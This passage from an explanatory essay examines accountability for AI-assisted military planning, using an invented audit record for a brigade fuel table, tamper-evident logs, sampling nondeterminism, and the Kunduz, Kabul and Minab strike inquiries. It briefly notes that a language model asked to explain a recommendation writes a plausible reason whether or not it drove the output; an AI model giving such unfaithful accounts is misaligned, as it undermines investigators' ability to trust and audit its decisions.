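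Rona writes that the International Criminal Court lacks jurisdiction because neither the United States nor Iran is a member. Iran could change that by formally accepting the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory, as Ukraine did before it joined. Iran could try to limit the period covered, but it could not limit the court to American suspects, so Iranian officials would risk prosecution for their own crimes in the same period. That may be one reason Tehran is still only considering accepting the court's jurisdiction.

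## Records and investigations after a failure

A commander can discipline an officer for skipping a check only if someone can establish that the officer skipped it. The signature on an approved plan does not show what the officer looked at before signing.

In March 2026 a US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes. Airwars (2026) and The Independent had asked about Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who died in an American strike in Iraq in February 2024. A senior US official had said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. If the military doesn't know whether a strike involved software, it can't find out whether anyone checked the software's output.

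### A record for one fuel table

An investigator needs to know which program and which version produced a plan. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times, and it has worked with at least one language model besides Claude. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn Pentagon declaration that a government version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, contributed to Maven workflows used to strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours. An investigator who knew only that Maven had recommended a strike would therefore not know which model or which data to examine.

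The invented record below is for the brigade's fuel plan, with one change: this time the program displays a warning.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Fuel table for the march, version 3 |
| Software | Supply planner 4.2, language model release of 12 August |
| Request | Full text of the planner's instructions, stored with the record |
| Inputs and dates | Route, 2 October; vehicle count, 1 October; fuel rate, program default, last changed in March 2024 |
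| Output shown | 67,500 litres, eight trucks |
| Comparisons made | Fuel needed against truck capacity: passed. Fuel rate against terrain: not available |
| Warnings | 14:02, "Default fuel rate in use". Captain A dismissed it at 14:02 and gave no reason |
| Edits | Captain A moved the refuelling halt from 04:00 to 04:30 |
| Review | Captain B opened the table at 14:20:05, opened no other document and approved it at 14:20:47 |
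| Validator's own figure | None entered |
| Signatures | Captain B, validator, 14:20; Colonel C, commander, 16:00 |
| Shown to the commander | Total fuel and number of trucks, without the warning |

This record would help an investigator separate the responsibilities of four parties. The software's maker provided no comparison with the terrain, but its program displayed a warning. Captain A dismissed the warning, and Captain B signed after 42 seconds without opening a source. The colonel never saw the warning, so the investigator would next ask who designed the commander's screen.

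The record has to include copies of the inputs, because a link to the database will show only what the entry says on the day of the investigation. If somebody has corrected the fuel rate since the march, the investigator will see the right figure and won't be able to tell from it why the plan was wrong.

The people under investigation should not be able to rewrite the log. One safeguard is to give each entry a code calculated from its own text and the previous entry's code,

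c_k = H(c_{k−1}, entry_k),

where H is a function whose result changes completely if even one character changes. Altering entry 12 changes its code and every later one. If an inspector outside the headquarters receives the latest code each day, nobody can alter the earlier entries without the inspector being able to detect it.

### Why running the model again may not help

If an investigator has an incomplete record and gives the language model the same request again, the new answer may differ from the one the planner saw.

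A language model gives every possible next fragment of text a score and usually picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. If fragment i has the score z_i, its probability is

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T),

where T, the temperature, controls how often the model picks a fragment other than the favourite. Two runs can diverge at any fragment, and everything after that point may then be different.

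Setting the temperature to zero makes the program always choose the fragment with the highest score, but the scores can vary slightly from run to run. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. A machine that kept only three significant digits would calculate (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010. Real machines keep more digits but still round, and a server may change the order of its additions depending on how many other requests it is handling. When two fragments have almost equal scores, this can change which one the program chooses. If each of 500 fragments has a 99.9 per cent chance of coming out the same, the whole answer will match only about 61 per cent of the time (0.999⁵⁰⁰).

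The model may also have changed or become unavailable before the investigation ends. The Pentagon wants to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release, while a serious investigation can last most of a year. Asking the model why it recommended something does not help much either, because it will write a plausible reason whether or not that reason influenced the recommendation.

Repeated runs can still show how common an error is. If 30 of 100 new summaries leave out the report of civilians near a target, testers should probably have found the omission. But only a saved copy of the summary on the planner's screen can show whether that summary left the report out.

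### What a log of approvals proves

Suppose that 3 per cent of the items in a plan are wrong and a careful validator catches 80 per cent of those. That validator approves 97.6 per cent of all items, while a colleague who clicks "approve" without reading approves 100 per cent. A single approval is therefore almost no evidence of which kind of validator gave it. A long run of approvals is better evidence, since a careful validator would approve 100 items in a row only about 9 per cent of the time (0.976¹⁰⁰).

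Times in a log are better evidence that a check was missed than that one took place. Nobody can compare a fuel table with the battalions' reports in 42 seconds. But as the circuit-board experiment suggested, a longer review time would not prove that Captain B was paying attention.

The earlier rule that validators work out an answer before they see the plan's figure provides better evidence. If the program enforces this rule by hiding the fuel total until Captain B has entered a calculation and its source, the log will contain two figures to compare. Captain B could still invent a number, but it probably wouldn't match the plan's.

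Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An essay on The Cove, an Australian Army forum, describes commanders who must answer for AI recommendations they cannot fully audit, under a ninety-second time limit. An automatic record takes none of that time, but it can only help the people who examine the decision later.

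Just Security compares 2026 bills before Congress that would require audit mechanisms for high-consequence uses of AI, the retention of records about targeting decisions, and a repository of incidents. It objects that the bills give little guidance on which records to keep so that a decision can be reconstructed. Most also concentrate on technical failures, and few require reports of people relying too much on software. Such a repository might contain nothing about Captain B's case, because the program worked as designed.

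The executive branch's practices are also unclear. In October, the ranking members of two House committees asked for a closed-door briefing on subjects including the retention of AI-related documents (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*).

### Kunduz and Kabul

Two earlier American inquiries had enough evidence to reconstruct how a strike went wrong, but they led to opposite decisions about punishment.

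On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), and killed 42 people. The intended target was an Afghan intelligence building about 450 metres away that the Taliban had seized. Central Command's investigation found that the crew had taken off early, without a full briefing and without the no-strike list. Communications equipment failed in flight. After the aircraft moved away from a suspected missile threat, its targeting system placed the target's coordinates in an open field. The crew therefore looked for a nearby building that fitted the description and chose the hospital.

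A minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram. Staff there had the no-strike list but didn't realise the coordinates matched an entry on it. A simple program could have made that comparison almost instantly.

The investigators concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. They did not call the attack a war crime, because nobody involved knew that the building was a hospital. Sixteen people, including a general, received administrative or disciplinary penalties, ranging from counselling and retraining to letters of reprimand and removal from command. None faced criminal charges. MSF thought the penalties were out of proportion to the deaths and wanted an independent international commission to investigate, because the military had in effect judged itself.

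On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military had followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing a bombing, but he worked for an aid organisation. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led the review and presented its results in November. He found no violation of the law and described an honest mistake caused by errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought a viewer could easily miss the child.

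Said left discipline to the commanders. Two senior generals recommended no punishment, and in December Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their advice. The Pentagon's spokesman said the process had broken down, but not because of negligence, misconduct or poor leadership. The head of the aid organisation that employed the driver called the decision shocking. Said also recommended assigning someone to challenge a target's identification before a strike, which would have been a form of independent check.

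The two decisions are less inconsistent than they look, because investigators identified rules that particular people had broken at Kunduz, whereas in Kabul they found a poor process that people had more or less followed. But by this reasoning, the fewer checks a headquarters assigns, the fewer people can fail to do them, and the easier it becomes to blame the process. Investigators who find a faulty process should therefore also ask who designed it and who knew about its faults.

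In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) argues that confirmation bias affected both strikes and that the law leaves a gap for accidents. Crootof writes that nobody should face criminal liability if nobody acted wilfully, but that the military then has too little reason to prevent further accidents.

### The Minab inquiry

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school at Minab, according to the Los Angeles Times. Within a week, analysts had completed the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, which answered basic questions such as whether the strike had hit its target. In March the Pentagon announced a fuller investigation under a general from outside Central Command. OPB reported in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) that investigators would interview everyone involved,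 "from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike".

The general submitted an initial report to Central Command in April. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, told a House committee that the investigation was coming to an end. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility for earlier mistaken strikes before their investigations finished. Cooper replied that the school was on an active cruise missile base, which made the case "more complex than the average strike" (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026, *US probe into strike on Iran girls' school near conclusion*). Archived copies of the school's website place it beside the base rather than on it.

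By early July the Pentagon had not ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant images and other intelligence. Cohen reports that a US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. A source familiar with the matter said the two could have run at the same time, and that the agency's work could have served as evidence.

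The official had a point. The agency maintains the database that listed the school as a naval base, so it would partly have been reviewing its own mistake. But investigators could have used the agency's analysis without letting it decide who was at fault. Cohen's sources suspect a political motive. In 2025 a third-stage assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job.

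The same US official said the delay after April was for further examination, since the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. That reasonably explains a long inquiry into causes, but not why the government could not first accept that its missiles had hit the school. According to the Associated Press (2026), the military had evidence of that almost immediately.

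In July, Common Dreams reported that 25 Democratic senators had asked for the findings and a plan to prevent a recurrence. In September, three senior senators asked that inspectors general have unrestricted access to examine reported AI failures, including Minab, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*.

By October, officials had been saying for months that the report was nearly complete. Advisers to Hegseth had told some staff that the Pentagon intended to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Publicly, the Pentagon said that the investigation was ongoing and that it had no updates. Mark Esper, a Secretary of Defense in Trump's first term, said the country should acknowledge its mistakes and fix them. The elections took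 place on 3 November, but there was still no sign of a published report in early December.

| | Kunduz, 2015 | Kabul, 2021 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US publicly accepts that it hit the wrong target | After 3 days | After 19 days | Not after nine months |
| Findings made public | Redacted report after about seven months | Briefing after about two months | None by early December |
| Discipline | 16 people, no criminal charges | Nobody | None made public |

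Both chambers of Congress have draft provisions in the annual defence bill that would force disclosure. The House version would give its armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon could delay disclosure by saying the investigation is continuing, so a fixed date would be harder to avoid. Giving the report to the committee also would not make it public.

The bill was in final negotiations on 2 December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain. If it fails, the Democrats will be able to use subpoenas instead, a power they gain when they take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

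### Confidential reports and public findings

Cohen reports that only a handful of officers could read the Minab interviews after Central Command "locked down" the material, although it could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. Such secrecy prevents public scrutiny and learning. Confidential safety reporting, by contrast, protects the person who reports an error while spreading the lesson.

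Civil aviation offers a model. Since 1976, NASA has collected reports of mistakes and near misses from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others, removed the names and shared what it learned. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. After serious military aircraft accidents, the US armed forces often run two investigations. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality to find the cause quickly, while a separate legal investigation gathers its own evidence for discipline, claims and public release.

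Confidential reporting suits planning software particularly well, because one report can reveal a fault that affects every user. Suppose ten planners in different brigades each notice the same wrong fuel rate in a table they have already signed. If fear of punishment leaves each with only a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that anyone does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If confidentiality raises each planner's chance to 30 per cent, the chance of at least one report rises to about 97 per cent.

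An investigation can avoid assigning blame and still produce few lessons. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. A US official said in Associated Press' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* that the Army's investigation looked for facts rather than wrongdoing and did not recommend discipline. The nearly 400-page report concluded that the Army had made "every effort" to prevent casualties. But according to Associated Press' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), that conclusion conflicts with some soldiers' sworn statements, and the report offers little analysis of what the Army should improve.

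The families received a briefing, but the Army has not published the report. In CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, several relatives said they were frustrated by a lack of accountability. A wounded major has asked for an outside investigation. The soldiers had been willing to describe the shortcomings. The difficulty came when the Army had to judge its own conduct, and confidentiality for witnesses would not have solved that problem.

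For planning errors, it is probably best to separate the two purposes, as aviation does. Staff could report near misses and honest mistakes in confidence to an office outside their chain of command. If people died, a separate investigation would publish what happened, which checks nobody did and what has changed, leaving out only details that would help an enemy. Someone who knowingly ignored a serious warning or signed for a check they had not done could still be disciplined. Captain B could therefore face discipline, while a planner who misread a fuel table and reported it normally would not.

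The Senate committee's bill would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to Arms Control Today. It could include an interdiction that the military reportedly called off after learning that AI-generated information in an intelligence report might be false. The three senators cited this incident in their September letter, although Gulf News notes that their material does not independently establish what happened. To help with mutual reliance, the repository would also need to record what the user thought the software had checked.

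Crootof proposes formal mechanisms to compensate civilians harmed by wartime accidents. After the Kunduz hospital strike, the United States offered $6,000 for each person killed, as a condolence payment rather than legal compensation. A formal scheme could pay families without requiring proof that an officer committed a crime. It would also reduce the pressure on an inquiry to find one guilty person when several people had each left verification to someone else.
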